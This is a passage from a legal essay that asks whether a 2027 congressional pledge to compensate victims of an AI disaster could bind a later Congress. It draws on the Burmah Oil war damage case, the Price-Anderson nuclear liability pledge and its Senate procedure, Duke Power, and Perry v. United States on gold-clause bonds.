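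Jefferson's arithmetic matters little in the test case, because the disaster comes only seven years after the pledge and roughly nine in ten adults alive in 2034 would already have been adults in 2027. It would matter more for a disaster in the 2050s.

Modern critics set a much shorter limit. The law professor Julian Eule argued in 1987 that Congress acts as the people's agent only until the next election, and David Dana and Susan Koniak have argued that majority rule means rule by the current majority. Taken strictly, these views would rule out much of ordinary government, since states issue 30-year bonds, sign treaties with no end date, and make contracts that outlast the officials who signed them. Posner and Vermeule add that a company's board can commit the company beyond the directors' own terms, and nobody thinks this betrays the shareholders. American courts have enforced many long-term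 government contracts against later legislatures, but, as Levinson and Sachs note, they have refused when a state tried to bargain away a power of government such as the protection of public safety.

These examples rebut the claim that a majority may never bind a later one, but they are a weaker defence of the AI pledge. When a government borrows, it receives money, the debt appears in its accounts, and the sum is known. A later legislature that repays the debt can otherwise govern as it likes. The pledge in the test case has no upper limit, brings in no money, and costs the Congress of 2027 nothing. Legislators could make many such promises before anyone noticed the total. The statute could partly meet this objection by limiting the amount or charging developers for the cover, because the majority making the promise would then have to consider its price.

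### Burmah Oil

A British dispute over who should pay for wartime destruction, which ended in 1965, showed how far a sovereign legislature can go. In the spring of 1942, the day before Japanese troops occupied Rangoon, British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations near the city so that the enemy could not use them.

Much of this account comes from Treasury minister Niall MacDermot's opening speech in the debate recorded in Hansard's *War Damage Bill*, part of the official record of Parliament. After the war, the British government gave companies with losses in Burma about £10 million as a final settlement, and was careful to call it help with rebuilding rather than compensation. Burmah Oil received about £4.75 million. The companies also sued in Burma, where the High Court rejected their claims in 1960, and then in Scotland. In a letter that Hansard dates to 13 June 1962,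 the government warned them that if they won, it would introduce legislation so that it would not have to pay.

In April 1964, in *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by three votes to two that the Crown had been entitled to destroy the installations but had to pay for them. The judges distinguished this destruction from battle damage, for which the Crown owed nothing. Burmah Oil's group was claiming over £31 million before interest. Eight other claimants and compound interest brought the total to nearly £160 million, although one member of Parliament said the company would pursue no more than £30 million. No court had yet valued any of the claims.

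MacDermot asked Parliament to abolish the right to compensation, for the past as well as the future. He argued that the judges' distinction was absurd, because an owner would get nothing if the army blew up a factory to block tanks but full compensation if it blew up the same factory to keep it from the enemy. He also thought it unfair to pay oil shareholders in full when war widows had to manage on small pensions. He said compensation should come through a general scheme, "to the extent which resources will permit".

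His defence of retroactivity was more careful. The usual objection is that people rely on the existing law. MacDermot replied that nobody had done so here, since the companies were not counting on payment when they let the army destroy their property, and lawyers had generally believed that no right to payment existed. He cited the Indemnity Act of 1920 as a precedent. That Act had also ended lawsuits over the conduct of a war, but Hansard records a speaker in the upper house pointing out that it gave the claimants a statutory compensation scheme instead.

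On 29 April 1965, the House of Lords returned the War Damage Bill with amendments that would have removed its retroactive effect. On 12 May, MacDermot asked the Commons to reject them, and it did (Hansard, 1965). The UK Parliament's *War Damage Act 1965* abolished the right to compensation for lawful acts of war whether they occurred "before or after the passing of this Act". It also required courts to dismiss pending cases if any party asked, leaving them to decide only costs. Parliament repealed the dismissal requirement in 1995, long after it had served its purpose, but kept the rest.

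Parliament had not promised Burmah Oil anything, so it broke no pledge. The company was better placed than AI victims would be because the country's highest court had recognised its right. But AI victims would have given up their claims above the cap in return for the pledge, and Burmah Oil had made no such exchange. A government that cancelled the AI pledge could still appeal to fairness, especially against insurers and large businesses. The outcome also resembles the part payment in the earlier model. The £4.75 million was about 15 percent of what the group later claimed before interest, and ministers treated it as a reason to pay no more.

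An American court might not have recognised the right to compensation. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require compensation for oil depots in Manila that the US Army had destroyed as the Japanese approached. Constitutional protection of property therefore gives claimants little help if judges decide that their loss was not a taking.

### Outside courts and treaties

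Burmah Oil had no other legal recourse. Britain was a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects possessions, but it did not let individuals or companies bring cases against it under the Convention until 1966.

Thirty years later the European Court of Human Rights decided a rather similar case, *Pressos Compania Naviera v. Belgium* (1995). Shipowners and their insurers blamed a series of collisions on negligent pilots, whose services the Belgian state provided or organised. In 1983 Belgium's highest civil court had held that the state could be liable for such negligence. A 1988 statute removed that liability, including for accidents up to 30 years earlier, and so extinguished the existing claims. Belgium said it needed to protect public finances, restore legal certainty and bring its law closer to that of its neighbours. MacDermot had used versions of the first two arguments.

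The Court first held that the shipowners had a possession that Belgium could take, because under Belgian law a claim for damages came into existence as soon as the damage occurred, even before any court had ruled on it. It then weighed the loss against Belgium's reasons. Those reasons might justify a new rule for future accidents, but not wiping out existing claims without compensation. Belgium had therefore violated the Convention, although the Court postponed deciding how much money the shipowners should receive.

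The line between future and existing claims is close to the one Marshall drew in 1810, but an outside court applied it, and the Belgian parliament could not overrule the judgment. In a country that belonged to the Convention, the legislature in the test case could still withdraw the pledge in 2033, but after the disaster it would have to justify doing so to judges whom other countries had helped appoint. Even so, *Pressos* would protect victims only if their claim counted as a possession. *Kopecký v. Slovakia* (2004) held that this requires a sufficient basis in national law, which a vague statement that parliament will compensate people might not provide. The Court also cannot seize a government's money and depends on the other member states to press for payment.

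A country can leave such arrangements too. While Britain belonged to the European Community, its courts had to set aside statutes that conflicted with Community law, and in the *Factortame* litigation of the early 1990s they did so to parts of a 1988 Act on fishing vessels. This exception to Dicey's doctrine lasted until Parliament chose to end it, and Britain left the European Union in 2020. A government could also leave the European Convention before a disaster happened. It could not leave to escape claims that had already arisen, because withdrawal requires six months' notice and does not cancel responsibility for earlier violations.

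None of this would help Americans, because the United States is not a party to the European Convention and has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. Congress could ask the president to put the AI pledge into a treaty, which would require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. But when a treaty and a federal statute conflict, American courts apply the later one, so a simple majority in both houses, with the president's signature, could override the treaty in domestic law. Congress would also have to appropriate the money before the Treasury could pay victims under the treaty.

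The treaty would still bind the United States internationally, as Posner and Vermeule note, and other governments could retaliate if the United States broke it. That might make a promise to compensate foreign victims harder to abandon. Canada, for example, could press a claim for Canadians harmed by an American AI model, but American victims would have no foreign government to press theirs.

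## The Price-Anderson pledge that Congress will act

American law already contains a promise much like the one in the test case. Since 1975 the Price-Anderson Act has stated that Congress will act if the damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the liability cap. No accident has come close to the cap, so nobody has yet had to rely on the promise.

### The layers below the pledge

Owners of large reactors must buy as much private liability insurance as insurers will sell, currently $500 million per plant site, and this insurance pays first. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service counted 95 participating reactors in February 2025, so this second layer would provide about $15.0 billion, for a total of $15.5 billion. A 5 percent surcharge on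 the owners can raise the total to $16.3 billion, the limit of the industry's liability.

The second layer is paid in slowly because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. The industry therefore pays at most $2.3 billion a year and would need more than six years to pay its full share. If claims come in faster than that, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, must ask Congress for an advance, or borrow from the Treasury as far as appropriation laws allow. The owners' later payments repay the advance with interest. Victims might therefore need a vote in Congress to get even the money below the cap promptly.

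The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to the largest payments so far, about $71 million in current dollars, all from the first layer. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, gives a better idea of what the pledge might have to cover. It caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. A similar accident at one American site would have a cap of $47.8 billion, because the owners would pay into the second layer once for each reactor. Victims would be more than $42 billion short.

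### How a contract became a pledge

In 1957 the government provided the second layer. Insurers were willing to cover about $60 million per plant, and the government agreed by contract to indemnify the operator by paying up to $500 million more of what the operator owed. The cap was the sum of the two, $560 million.

The $500 million figure had little scientific basis. The law professor Dobbins (2019) writes in *Promise, Peril, and Procedure* that Senator Clinton Anderson and a congressional staff director chose it as the midpoint between zero and a billion dollars. Anderson later said he had wanted a figure that would not "frighten the country or the Congress to death". A government study published the same year as the Act estimated that a very unlikely but possible accident could cause as much as $7 billion in property damage.

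At first, the promise that Congress would act if damages exceeded the cap appeared only in committee reports, not in the statute. A 1965 House report said it was "obvious that Congress would have to review the problem and take appropriate action" after such a disaster. It described the cap mainly as a way to bring the matter back to Congress, not as a final bar to relief.

Congress moved the promise into the statute in 1975, in the same law that began to replace the government's money with the industry's. That law required each reactor owner to contribute between $2 million and $5 million after an accident, and the NRC chose $5 million. By 1978, the 63 plants would together have paid $315 million and private insurance $140 million, while the government's share had fallen from $500 million to $105 million. As more reactors opened, the private money passed $560 million and the cap rose with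 it. Today the government signs these indemnity contracts only with operators whose required cover is below $560 million, which excludes every large reactor. Large commercial reactors therefore no longer have an enforceable federal contract, and the only federal contribution left for them is the pledge.

The 1975 version stated that Congress would review the accident and "take whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate to protect the public", but did not mention compensation or money. Congress rewrote and strengthened the pledge in 1988, although some secondary accounts report that it was dropped. The current text, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, commits Congress to whatever action "is determined to be necessary" to provide the public with "full and prompt compensation" for every liability claim arising from the disaster. These actions may include approving compensation plans and appropriating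 funds. Congress extended the Act in 2005 and 2024 without changing the pledge. The 2024 extension allows new indemnity agreements until the end of 2065.

The 1988 wording is better for victims in one respect, because it refers to full compensation and the 1975 wording referred only to protecting the public. In the test case, a Congress that paid $60 billion of the $270 billion could claim to have met the 1975 standard, but it could hardly claim to have met the 1988 one. But the text doesn't specify who determines what is necessary, and if Congress does, it can determine that less is necessary. The verbs also look deliberately chosen. Congress "will" review the accident and "will" take action, which can be a mere prediction, while elsewhere in the same section the usual word for a legal duty, "shall", is used for the NRC, the Secretary of Energy and the President.

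A neighbouring clause makes the pledge cheaper to keep by stating that the cap does not prevent Congress from taxing reactor owners to fund compensation. The cap limits what victims can win from the industry in court, but Congress could still collect the rest from the same companies through a tax. An AI statute could contain the same clause, which would give the legislators of 2034 an answer for voters who asked why taxpayers should pay for a rich company's failure. The developers would lobby against the tax, with the advantage that the cap was already law.

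The 1988 law also told the President to set up a commission to study how to compensate the victims of a catastrophic nuclear accident fully. It was to have 7 to 11 members, with no more than a bare majority from one party, and it reported in 1990. Congress asked it for recommendations on three subjects: whether an agency should decide claims instead of the courts, who should be paid first if money ran short, and how to treat illnesses that appear years later. All three are serious problems that an AI disaster could also raise, but none concerns how to make sure that Congress votes the money.

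### From the accident to a vote

The 1988 law added a procedure for keeping the pledge. For an accident at a commercial reactor, it runs as follows:

1. If damage is likely to exceed the cap, the NRC surveys its causes and extent and reports to Congress, the courts and the public.
2. An insurer or anyone else with an interest asks a federal district court to determine that liability may exceed the cap.
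3. Within 90 days of that finding, the President sends Congress an estimate of the losses above the cap, a range of possible sources of money, at least one plan for full and prompt compensation, and a list of any new legal powers the plan requires.
4. The Senate then has 60 days to pass a joint resolution approving a plan. A joint resolution becomes law in the same way as a bill, so the House must pass it too and the President must sign it, unless Congress overrides a veto.
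5. If a Senate committee holds the resolution for 20 days without reporting it, a senator who supports it can move to take it away from the committee. The Senate may debate that motion for no more than an hour.
6. The Senate debates the resolution itself for no more than ten hours, without amendments, and votes.

The limit on debate is the most valuable part because it lets a simple majority pass the resolution. Debate ends automatically, so supporters do not need the usual 60 votes to end it. The ban on amendments also helps by keeping senators from adding unrelated projects to the resolution or cutting the plan on the floor.

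Once the court has made this finding, insurers and reactor owners may pay out no more than 15 percent of the cap until the court is satisfied that further payments fit a fair plan of distribution. That limit is currently about $2.4 billion. It keeps money in the fund for people who fall ill later, but it slows payment to everyone else while Congress considers the President's plan.

The procedure has larger gaps. It does not apply in the House of Representatives, where the majority's leaders could decline to schedule a vote. In the Senate it has only the force of an ordinary rule, and the text states that the Senate has a constitutional right to change it at any time. A majority that did not want to vote on compensation could change the rule first, though it would have to do so in public.

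The resolution might not release any money even if it passed. The statute prescribes the resolution's wording, which approves a numbered compensation plan but does not state that an appropriation is made. Under the rule described in the first section, a law without such a statement is not an appropriation. The pledge also lists approving plans and appropriating funds as separate actions. Congress would therefore probably have to pass a second law to fund the plan, and the procedure would not protect that law from the usual delays in the Senate. The prescribed wording still has a blank for a date beginning with "19", which suggests that nobody has reviewed it closely for some time.

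Congress can take more than 60 calendar days, because days do not count if either chamber has adjourned for more than three days to a fixed date, and the count starts again if Congress adjourns without setting a date to return. If the AI statute copied this procedure and a court made its finding on 1 October 2034, the President could wait until 30 December to send a plan, and a new Congress would take office four days later. Keeping the 2027 promise would then depend on legislators elected in November 2034, after a campaign in which the cost of the disaster would surely have been an issue.

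If the Senate does not pass the resolution in time, the plan does not count as approved under the pledge. Congress could still pass another relief law by the normal route, but the statute does not provide automatic payment, lift the cap, or require the President to submit a second plan. The procedure only makes it harder for senators to avoid a decision.

### The promise to contractors

In the same section of the U.S. Code, Congress uses mandatory language for a promise it intends the government to honour. The Department of Energy hires companies to run its nuclear sites, including weapons laboratories. The Secretary of Energy "shall" enter into indemnity agreements with these contractors and "shall indemnify" them for damage to the public, up to a limit per accident. That limit was $16.6 billion after an inflation adjustment in 2023.

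Congress has not set aside money for these indemnities, and officials are normally forbidden to commit the government to payments before Congress has appropriated funds. Another clause of the statute lifts that prohibition for the indemnities and lets the Secretary sign contracts and incur obligations in advance. The government therefore owes the money as soon as the contract's conditions are met, whatever the Congress of the day thinks of the accident. The Secretary still needs an appropriation to pay, but if the government refused to pay, the contractor could sue on the signed agreement.

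The indemnity goes to the contractor, but it helps victims indirectly by ensuring that the company they sue can pay. Above $16.6 billion, victims have the same pledge that Congress will act as the neighbours of a commercial reactor. The difference between the two promises may simply reflect bargaining power, since a contractor can refuse to run a weapons site without a binding indemnity and the people who live nearby have no such leverage. A government would also have reason to fear signing an unlimited indemnity. From 1988 to 2005, the contractors' indemnity had to rise with the cover required of commercial reactors but could not fall with it. Congress then replaced this arrangement with a fixed sum, adjusted for inflation.

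The comparison shows that Congress would not have to repeat the pledge's weak wording in an AI statute. It could authorise an official to sign indemnity agreements with developers for a stated amount above the private layers. Congress would then have to set that amount in 2027, which it would prefer not to do.

### Duke Power

Opponents of nuclear power challenged the cap before any accident had tested it. In 1973 an environmental group, a labour union and 40 people who lived near two planned power stations in North and South Carolina sued the Duke Power Company and the federal regulator. They argued that the cap violated the Fifth Amendment by depriving accident victims of their right to damages without due process of law. They estimated that victims would recover only about 2.5 percent of their losses under the cap.

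The federal district court agreed with them in 1977. It held that the amount victims could recover had no rational relation to what they might lose, which could be many times the cap. It also found that the Act encouraged carelessness and gave victims nothing in return for the claims it took away. The court held that the Act denied victims the equal protection of the laws as well, because it placed the cost of nuclear power on the few people an accident happened to injure, while all of society benefited from the electricity.

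In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. All nine justices voted to reverse, but three did so because they thought the case did not belong in federal court. There had been no accident, and the plaintiffs had got into court partly by showing that the plants would warm two lakes they used for recreation. Justice Potter Stewart objected that an interest in the temperature of a lake did not entitle anyone to challenge a limit on liability for an accident that might never happen.

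Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the other six, treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which the courts uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational. He found it rational to have a cap because Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, and the companies had said they would not do so with unlimited liability. The figure of $560 million was harder to defend. Burger admitted that any figure would be arbitrary in a sense, but he accepted this one because an accident that exceeded the cap was extremely unlikely and Congress had committed itself by statute to act if one happened.

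The pledge also helped answer the complaint that victims got nothing in return. The Court doubted that the Constitution required a substitute for the lost claims, but found that the Act provided a "reasonably just substitute". Victims had an assured fund of $560 million and a commitment from Congress to do more if the fund ran out. After a serious accident, they would not need to prove fault, because the Act made operators give up most of their legal defences.

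Much of this reasoning depended on what victims could have collected without the Act. An expert had testified that Duke, one of the largest utilities in the country, could pay no more than about $200 million in damages before becoming insolvent. The head of the NRC had told Congress in 1975 that "it is collecting a judgment, not filing a lawsuit, that counts". On that view, an unlimited claim against a company with limited money is worth less than a smaller claim on a secure fund. The view is sensible, but it also counts against the pledge, because victims have no assured way to collect on the pledge either.

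In footnote 31, the Court offered evidence that Congress could be relied on. In 1947 a cargo of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded at Texas City, Texas. The Supreme Court held in 1953 that the federal government was not liable, but Congress passed a relief act in 1955. Congress also authorised full compensation for victims of the flood after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed. Congress had promised nothing in advance in either case. The Court concluded that Price-Anderson improved on these precedents because it added a guaranteed fund and an express commitment.

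Two examples are not many, and both favour the Court's conclusion more than a typical disaster would. The government had built the Teton Dam and had been involved in producing the fertiliser that exploded at Texas City. Legislators might feel less responsible for the failure of a private company's AI model than for damage connected with a government project. The Texas City victims also waited eight years for their relief act, as long as the victims in the first section's worked example.

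The Court's answer to the charge of carelessness would be weaker for AI too. The Court relied on the strict licensing process for reactors, and on the prospect that an accident would cost the utility heavily and might bankrupt it. AI developers need no comparable federal licence to train or release a model. An AI model can also do great harm without damaging the data centre that runs it, whereas a reactor accident destroys the reactor.

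### Could a court enforce it?

Dobbins finds it nearly inconceivable that a court would make Congress keep the pledge by ordering it to approve an expensive compensation plan. The Act does not expressly give uncompensated victims a right to challenge a refusal, and the Constitution gives Congress almost complete control over appropriations. A court would probably dismiss the case as a political question, which judges leave to the elected branches. Judges do this when the Constitution assigns a decision to another branch or when they have no workable legal standard for making it. Dobbins thinks both grounds would apply, the second because the Act does not define how much money full compensation would take.

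The first ground seems decisive against an order to Congress, but the second is more doubtful. The 1988 wording refers to "all public liability claims", and courts routinely value injuries and property damage. The district court handling the accident would have to total the claims anyway to divide the money below the cap, so it could probably calculate how much remained unpaid. But the pledge may not mean that victims are owed that amount, and a judge would have no one to order to pay it.

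Judges can sometimes award money against the government without ordering Congress to act, but only under a law that entitles the claimant to payment. The pledge probably does not qualify, because it describes what Congress will do later and does not state that the United States owes victims compensation. Congress did create a legal duty to pay in the contractor clauses, so a judge would have good reason to think it intentionally left one out of the pledge.

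Dobbins sees some value in the pledge. He expects Congress to face strong political pressure to help victims soon after an accident, and the model in the second section gives the same result for the first part of the money. The pledge could strengthen that pressure a little, because it gives victims and their representatives a text to quote, and the Senate procedure forces a vote while the disaster is still fairly recent. Even so, he calls the exchange "a rather poor trade" for victims, who give up legally enforceable claims in return for a promise they could not enforce in court.

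The pledge's only clear legal effect so far has been to help persuade the Supreme Court to uphold the cap in 1978, which benefited reactor owners. The Court did not suggest that judges would step in if Congress broke its word, so the victims of a future accident would bear that risk.

### If Congress did nothing

If Congress didn't keep its pledge, victims might return to court and challenge the cap instead of trying to enforce the pledge. They could argue that the Supreme Court accepted the cap in 1978 as part of a package, and that without the part Congress failed to deliver, the package is no longer a just substitute for their claims. If they won, they could sue the responsible company for damages above the cap. This argument avoids the political question because the victims would be asking a judge to refuse to apply an unconstitutional statute, which judges do fairly often, rather than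 to appropriate money.

A challenge to the cap after Congress failed to act would still be hard to win. The U.S. Supreme Court never decided that the Constitution required a substitute at all. The fund and the relief from proving fault would still exist, and a judge might find them sufficient without the pledge. The companies would add that they had built their plants in reliance on the cap. The Court said that one of the Act's key purposes was to remove doubt about private liability, and a cap that vanished whenever Congress failed to act would leave much of that doubt in place. In the nuclear case, winning might also gain the victims little. If a utility could pay only a few hundred million dollars before going bankrupt, removing the cap would barely reduce tens of billions in unpaid claims.

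With AI, victims could gain much more from having the cap struck down, and could be more likely to succeed. The Court believed that Price-Anderson generally gave victims more than they could have collected in private lawsuits. That might not be true of the 2027 statute. If the developer responsible could pay $100 billion, the $30 billion cap would cost victims $70 billion, and the pledge would be the main thing they had received in exchange. A court asked to approve the statute in advance would have to rely on the pledge more than the Court did in 1978, and might examine more closely whether it was reliable. A court asked after Congress had refused to act would know that the pledge was unreliable.

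Dobbins argues for closer judicial scrutiny of Price-Anderson on other grounds. He objects to the number of special procedures Congress put in one statute, and he notes that *Duke Power* rested on assumptions from before Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The 1978 opinion cited a government study that estimated the chance of a $14 billion accident at about one in a billion per reactor each year, though it also cited the Environmental Protection Agency's thorough criticism of that study. Nobody has an equivalent estimate for AI. If Congress passed an AI statute to deal with losses above the cap, it would find it awkward to argue that those losses were too remote to matter.

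The plaintiffs also argued that an accident would amount to a government taking of their property, for which the Constitution requires just compensation. The Supreme Court replied in footnote 39 that Price-Anderson had not removed the existing right to sue the United States for a taking, but it declined to decide whether a nuclear accident would qualify as one. Victims would have to show that the government was responsible for damage done by a private company. They could point to the finding in *Duke Power* that the plants would probably not have been built without the Act. But encouraging a dangerous industry is different from taking the property it later destroys, and the British and American wartime cases described earlier show how reluctant governments and judges can be to pay even for property that the army destroyed on purpose.

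### Terrorism and space launches

Two other federal schemes also stop at a limit and leave the rest to Congress, but neither promises as much as Price-Anderson.

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks, up to $100 billion of insured losses in a year. Above that, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has paid its required share owes anything more. The original Act left Congress to decide how to make "any payments" for the excess and where to find the money, wording that allows for no payment at all. Policyholders know that cover ends at $100 billion and can try to buy more elsewhere. People near a reactor can't buy such cover, because ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents.

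The commercial space launch law contains a similar pledge, which dates from the same year as the current nuclear one. A launch company must insure itself against injuring bystanders or damaging their property. The government pays successful claims above that insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, but only to the extent that an appropriation or other later legislation provides for it. As in the nuclear scheme, the President has 90 days to propose a compensation plan, and the Senate has a fast procedure for considering it. The "shall" in this statute is stronger than the "will" in Price-Anderson, but making payment conditional on later legislation removes most of that strength.

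The launch statute also treats victims better by leaving the company's liability uncapped. If Congress votes nothing, or if claims exceed the government's layer, victims can still pursue the company for the rest. A large AI developer might be able to pay, even though a small rocket company might not. If the 2027 statute in the test case had left victims that claim, they would depend much less on the Congress of 2034.

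## Perry v. United States and the promises Congress cannot cancel

The nuclear and space-launch pledges are easy to break because Congress must still vote to provide the money. A government bond is a much firmer promise, because the lender has already paid and the bond states what the government must repay and when. In 1933 Congress changed the terms of about $21 billion of federal debt, and in *Perry v. United States* (1935) the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether it could.

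### Perry's bond

In 1918 the government borrowed for the First World War by selling Liberty bonds, which promised repayment "in United States gold coin of the present standard of value". The gold dollar of the time contained 25.8 grains of gold, nine-tenths pure. If a later government put less gold in the dollar, it would still have to repay lenders by the old standard.

In the spring of 1933, during the Depression, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered people to hand in their gold coins and bullion. On 5 June Congress passed a joint resolution declaring that clauses that promised creditors payment in gold were against public policy. It let every debtor, including the federal government, pay dollar for dollar in ordinary currency. The following January, Roosevelt cut the weight of the gold dollar to 15 5/21 grains.

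John M. Perry, who argued his own case, owned a $10,000 Liberty bond that the Treasury had called for repayment in April 1934. He wanted gold of the old weight or its equivalent in new dollars:

10,000 × 25.8 ÷ 15 5/21 = $16,931.25

The Treasury offered Perry $10,000, so $6,931.25 was in dispute. But some $12 billion of gold-clause bonds were still outstanding when the Court ruled. At the same ratio, their holders could have claimed about $8.3 billion more than face value, when the whole federal debt was about $28.5 billion.

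### Why Congress could not repudiate the debt

The government's lawyers used a version of the argument from equal power, telling the U.S. Supreme Court that earlier Congresses could not restrict the 1933 Congress's constitutional power to regulate the value of money. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes rejected this argument. He reasoned that if Congress could cancel its promise about the kind of money it would pay, it could also cancel its promise about the amount, and the credit of the United States would be "an illusory pledge".

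Hughes based his answer on the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress borrow "on the credit of the United States". A borrower who may ignore the debt is not pledging any credit, so he concluded that the power to borrow includes the power to make binding promises. The government objected that a sovereign cannot contract away its powers, but Hughes replied that making binding promises is itself a sovereign power. He added that in the United States the people are sovereign, and they had given Congress the power to create debts but not to cancel them. On the same day, the Court let Congress cancel the gold clauses in private bonds, because private contracts cannot obstruct its power over money. Hughes held that Congress could not do the same to its own debts, so the joint resolution was unconstitutional as applied to Perry's bond.

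The 1917 statute that authorised the bonds was not entrenched, because the Congress of 1933 was free to repeal it and stop selling them. But it could not cancel the debts that earlier sales had created. Marshall had made much the same distinction in 1810, when he let Georgia repeal its land statute but not take back the land.

### Why Perry recovered nothing extra

Perry lost anyway. Hughes treated the amount Perry could recover as a separate question, and reasoned as follows:

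1. Perry was suing for breach of contract, so he could recover only what the breach had cost him. The Court of Claims, where he had sued, could not award nominal damages, the token sum that some courts give for a breach that caused no loss.
2. Congress had lawfully used its power over money to take gold coins out of circulation and restrict their export.
3. If the Treasury had paid Perry in gold coins, he could not have sold them freely at home or shipped them abroad.
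4. The coins would therefore have been worth only what he could lawfully do with them, which was to use them as ordinary money inside the United States.
5. The American economy had adjusted to the new dollar, and Perry had not tried to show that his $10,000 had lost any buying power.
6. An extra $6,931.25 would have been "an unjustified enrichment".

The third step is the weak point, because the government, as debtor, had itself imposed the restrictions that made the coins worth less. Even so, a Congress that simply refused to pay AI victims could not rely on this reasoning. A victim who is owed $1 million and receives nothing has lost $1 million, whatever has happened to the currency. The reasoning could matter if an AI statute promised payments that rose with an index and a later Congress paid only the original dollar amounts. Victims would then have to prove that they had lost buying power,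 which Perry never tried to do.

Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, who supplied the fifth vote against Perry, thought the Court should have stopped once it decided that Perry could recover nothing. He deplored the government's refusal to pay as a repudiation, but he thought the power to regulate money made the government immune from liability. If that power could defeat Perry's claim, Stone did not see how the bond could be superior to it. He wrote that it would not help Perry to hear that he had "an inviolable right" when the Court denied him any remedy. He also pointed out that the government could make the whole question speculative by no longer allowing bondholders to sue.

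Justice James McReynolds, writing for the four dissenters, said the Court had made default "both easy and safe". The dissenters agreed with Hughes that Congress could not destroy the debt, but they would also have made the government pay the value of the promised gold in current money. They saw no difficulty in calculating that amount. McReynolds noted that in June 1934 Congress had approved a payment of $23,862,750.78 to the government of the Philippines for its losses, so Congress could evidently calculate such losses when it wanted to pay a creditor.

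*Section Four and Public Credit Clause* (2011), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, calls the authority for Hughes's view "slender" because it comes from a plurality opinion in one case. Only four justices joined that opinion in full, but the dissenters shared Hughes's view of repudiation, so eight of the nine justices thought that Congress had exceeded its power, even though five let the government keep the money.

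### Congress closes the courts

The decision left open the possibility that another bondholder could prove a loss. Roosevelt asked Congress to remove that possibility in his *Message to Congress on Gold Clauses in Government Bonds* (1935). He argued that a handful of litigants were speculating at the public's expense, and that bonds with gold clauses sold for no more than bonds without them. He wrote that permission to sue the government was "an act of grace" that Congress could grant or withhold. The Senate passed the measure 53 to 24 on 8 August (Voteview, *74th Congress > Senate > Vote 109*), and Roosevelt signed it on 27 August.

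In the new resolution, *Authorizing exchange of coins and currencies and immediate payment of gold-clause securities* (1935), the U.S. Congress offered every holder early repayment of the face value with interest. It withdrew the government's consent to gold-clause suits, except those begun by 1 January 1936 and those claiming no more than face value. It also prohibited the use of any appropriation, past or future, to pay more than dollar for dollar, except in the suits it still allowed, so a Treasury official who thought the bondholders were right could not pay them more. The bar on suits remains in the U.S. Code, in *§ 5118. Gold clauses and consent to sue*.

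Some holders sued before the deadline, one of them for $1.07. In *Smyth v. United States* (1937), they argued that the Treasury's call for early repayment was invalid because it had never intended to pay the value of the gold, and that their bonds were therefore still earning interest. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the call notices had ended the interest whatever form of payment the holders were owed, and it declined to say whether *Perry* was right. Stone went further, arguing that government bonds deserved no more protection from the power over money than private bonds. He saw little sense in letting a debt limit the government's other powers when the government could always refuse to be sued over it.

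### A right and a remedy

The bondholders still had a right, because the law recognised the government's duty to them, but they had lost their remedy, the means of enforcing that duty. The Court had explained the difference between a right and a remedy the year before *Perry*, in a case about soldiers' insurance.

During the First World War, the government sold American soldiers cheap insurance against death and total disability, and more than 4.6 million people applied for about $40 billion of cover. The soldiers paid premiums, but the government bore the running costs and the extra losses that war caused. In March 1933 Congress passed the Economy Act to cut spending. One clause in its long section on veterans' benefits repealed "all laws granting or pertaining to yearly renewable term insurance". Two beneficiaries sued for payment on policies whose holders had died in 1924 and 1929.

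In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court held that the repeal could not cancel claims under the soldiers' insurance policies. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the policies were contracts because the soldiers had paid premiums, even though Congress had created the scheme out of benevolence and expected to lose money on it. Contracts with the government are property protected by the Fifth Amendment. Brandeis classed veterans' pensions as gratuities, which are benefits the government grants by choice and may withdraw for the future. Pensions involved no agreement and created no vested right, which is a right that a later law cannot take away. Congress could therefore cut pensions to save money in the Depression, but cancelling the insurance would be "an act of repudiation".

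Brandeis then explained that Congress could have achieved its aim by withdrawing the government's consent to be sued. That consent was a privilege, which Congress could withdraw at any time, even if it had given it in return for money. Congress could remove every remedy, in agencies as well as courts, without necessarily repudiating the debt, because it might still choose to pay. The beneficiaries won because Congress had instead tried to cancel their right to payment. The Court refused to treat the failed repeal as a withdrawal of the remedy, since nobody could tell whether Congress would have wanted that. In August 1935 Congress used the method Brandeis had described.

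Justices quoted Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, in support of both halves of this doctrine. Hughes and McReynolds both quoted his 1795 statement to the Senate that a government making a contract gives up its power to legislate about that contract and becomes a moral agent, with the same obligations as an individual. But Brandeis quoted *The Federalist*, where Hamilton had written a few years earlier that a nation's contracts with individuals are "only binding on the conscience of the sovereign".

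AI victims would gain something from a right even if Congress could take away the remedy. Congress can defeat a mere pledge by doing nothing, but it would have to pass a new law to stop victims who have a contract and can sue under existing law. Passing a law requires several bodies to agree, which makes an unfunded pledge less likely to be paid but would here protect the victims. In the second section's model, the legal cost of refusal was $100 billion. A law like the 1935 resolution would remove most of that cost, but the legislators who voted for it would have to defend it at the next election.

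### The Public Debt Clause

Hughes also relied on section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which dates from just after the Civil War. Its first sentence forbids questioning the "validity of the public debt" authorised by federal law, expressly including debts for pensions and bounties to those who suppressed the rebellion. The next sentence voids the Confederacy's "debts, obligations and claims". According to *Arrest Me. I Question the Validity of the Public Debt* (2011), on the legal blog Point of Order, Republicans feared that Southern members returning to Congress would help repudiate the Union's war debts or pay the Confederacy's.

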